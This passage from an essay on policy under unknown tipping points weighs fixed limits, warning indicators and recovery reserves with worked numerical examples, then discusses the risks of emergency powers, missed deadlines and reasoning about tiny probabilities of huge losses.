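Since nobody knows T in a slow decline, it may be easier to shorten τ, for instance by training engineers and passing the necessary laws before anyone is sure they are needed. Broeders and Mongelli, in *The Paris Agreement ten years later*, argue that climate policy must match reaction time to the time left. They are encouraged by fast collective responses such as those to the Year 2000 software problem and Covid-19. Responding fast was easier in those cases than in a slow decline, which usually has no known date or obvious shock. Everyone knew the date of the software problem years ahead, and Covid-19 was visibly killing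 people.

### Three practical rules

The simplest rule is to set a fixed limit, such as a maximum amount of salt in the soil, and not exceed it. This works even if no warning signs appear before the threshold. But because the limit is partly arbitrary, someone can always argue that a slightly higher one would be just as good, and the argument will be equally persuasive after each increase. It is sensible to guard against this by revising the limit only in response to new evidence about the threshold or the harm crossing it would cause.

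A fixed limit can also be wrong from the start, because the threshold may come earlier than anyone thought possible. Or it may become pointless, like a rule that conserves coal long after everyone has switched to better fuels. If people can't revise the limit at all, they keep making sacrifices for protection they no longer need.

The second rule is to act when a measured indicator reaches a certain level. If the indicator is good, people avoid stopping too early. In the example where crossing the threshold loses 1,000, suppose a sign always appears ten steps before the threshold and people can stop at once. They then gain 90.5 on average, compared with 50 under the fixed limit.

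This advantage disappears if the sign is even moderately unreliable. If it fails to appear one time in ten, and people who see no sign continue to step 150, the average result falls to about −4. The sign has to appear about 96 percent of the time to do better than the fixed limit, and the warning signals studied so far are far less reliable than that for whole societies. If stopping takes more than ten steps, even a perfect sign comes too late. Officials may also learn to improve the indicator without improving what it measures, for example by testing only the best fields.

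Letting an indicator move the stopping point earlier is safer than letting it move the point later, because a false alarm would forfeit a few steps' gains, while a false reassurance could lead to a loss of 1,000.

The third rule is to maintain the capacity to recover, whatever the cause of the decline. People can store seeds, train more apprentices than they need and leave accessible coal in the ground. This requires no estimate of the threshold, and it reduces the harm from mistakes. If people overshoot the limit and stop at step 60, the expected value is −40 when crossing the threshold means a loss of 1,000, but +40 if preparations have cut that loss to 200. The best limit is 50 in both cases. People can safely ignore the limit only if preparations bring the loss below 100.

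This capacity costs money every year and shows no benefit until something goes wrong, so it is an easy target for budget cuts. It can encourage people to take more risks because they trust their reserves. It does little if a regime prevents recovery or if society no longer wants to recover. A government that controls the seed stores could also use them to stay in power.

### Emergency powers, missed deadlines and tiny chances

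Announcing a last chance can be dangerous because it gives rulers a reason to demand exceptional powers and to keep them. For centuries, Roman dictators held office for at most six months, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The Nazi government suspended civil liberties by decree after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, and the decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

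Suppose a civilization has a 20 percent chance of ruining its soil beyond repair. Emergency rule would cut this to 10 percent but has a 15 percent chance of becoming permanent, which would be just as bad. If the two risks are independent, emergency rule raises the total chance of disaster to 23.5 percent, though a government that counted only the risk to the soil would think the danger had halved.

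One safeguard is to make emergency powers expire automatically, but expiry dates can fail in the same way as the self-torturer's plan. Egypt's state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 lasted until 2012 because parliament kept renewing it for limited periods. Capping the number of renewals would be a stronger safeguard, especially if independent courts can enforce the cap. Acting early also helps, because a government that starts 30 years before a limit can use ordinary taxes and laws, while one that starts in the last year may have only coercion left.

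Missed deadlines can also reduce the public's trust in experts, as Kopp and colleagues fear for climate science. In the worked example, a warning to stop at step 50 is good advice, but people who ignore it and stop at step 60 have probably escaped. Experts can limit the loss of trust by saying what each further step risks, instead of presenting the limit as the moment when disaster strikes. "Every step from here has a 1 in 100 chance of losing us 1,000" is still true at step 60. It also gives people a reason to stop there, whereas a missed last chance suggests that stopping is useless. But a statement about risk is less likely than a date to get a government's attention.

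The remaining objection is that very large stakes can make every other consideration irrelevant. Lenton and colleagues write that if a cascade of damaging tipping points is possible and "a global tipping point cannot be ruled out", civilization faces an existential threat and cost-benefit analysis won't help. But there are many things people can't rule out. On Bostrom's minimum of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, even a one in a billion chance of losing them all is equivalent to an expected loss of ten million lives. In the worked example, if crossing the threshold means a loss of a million and each of the first 50 steps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it, the expected loss from each of those steps is 10, so people shouldn't take even the first.

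One reply is that stopping could also lead to unlikely disasters. A civilization that gives up a useful practice might become too poor to deflect an asteroid, or its government might use the ban to entrench itself. If people have no evidence about which of these risks is greater, counting only those on one side will mislead them. A claim about a tiny probability should therefore change a decision only if there is some evidence that it favours one option over the others. This reply is weaker when a danger has a known mechanism, as salt in the soil does.

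Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some level. This can make decisions manageable, but people have to apply the cut-off to a whole course of action. If a civilization treats a 0.1 percent chance of crossing the threshold as negligible and accepts it every year, it has a 63 percent chance of crossing within a thousand years.
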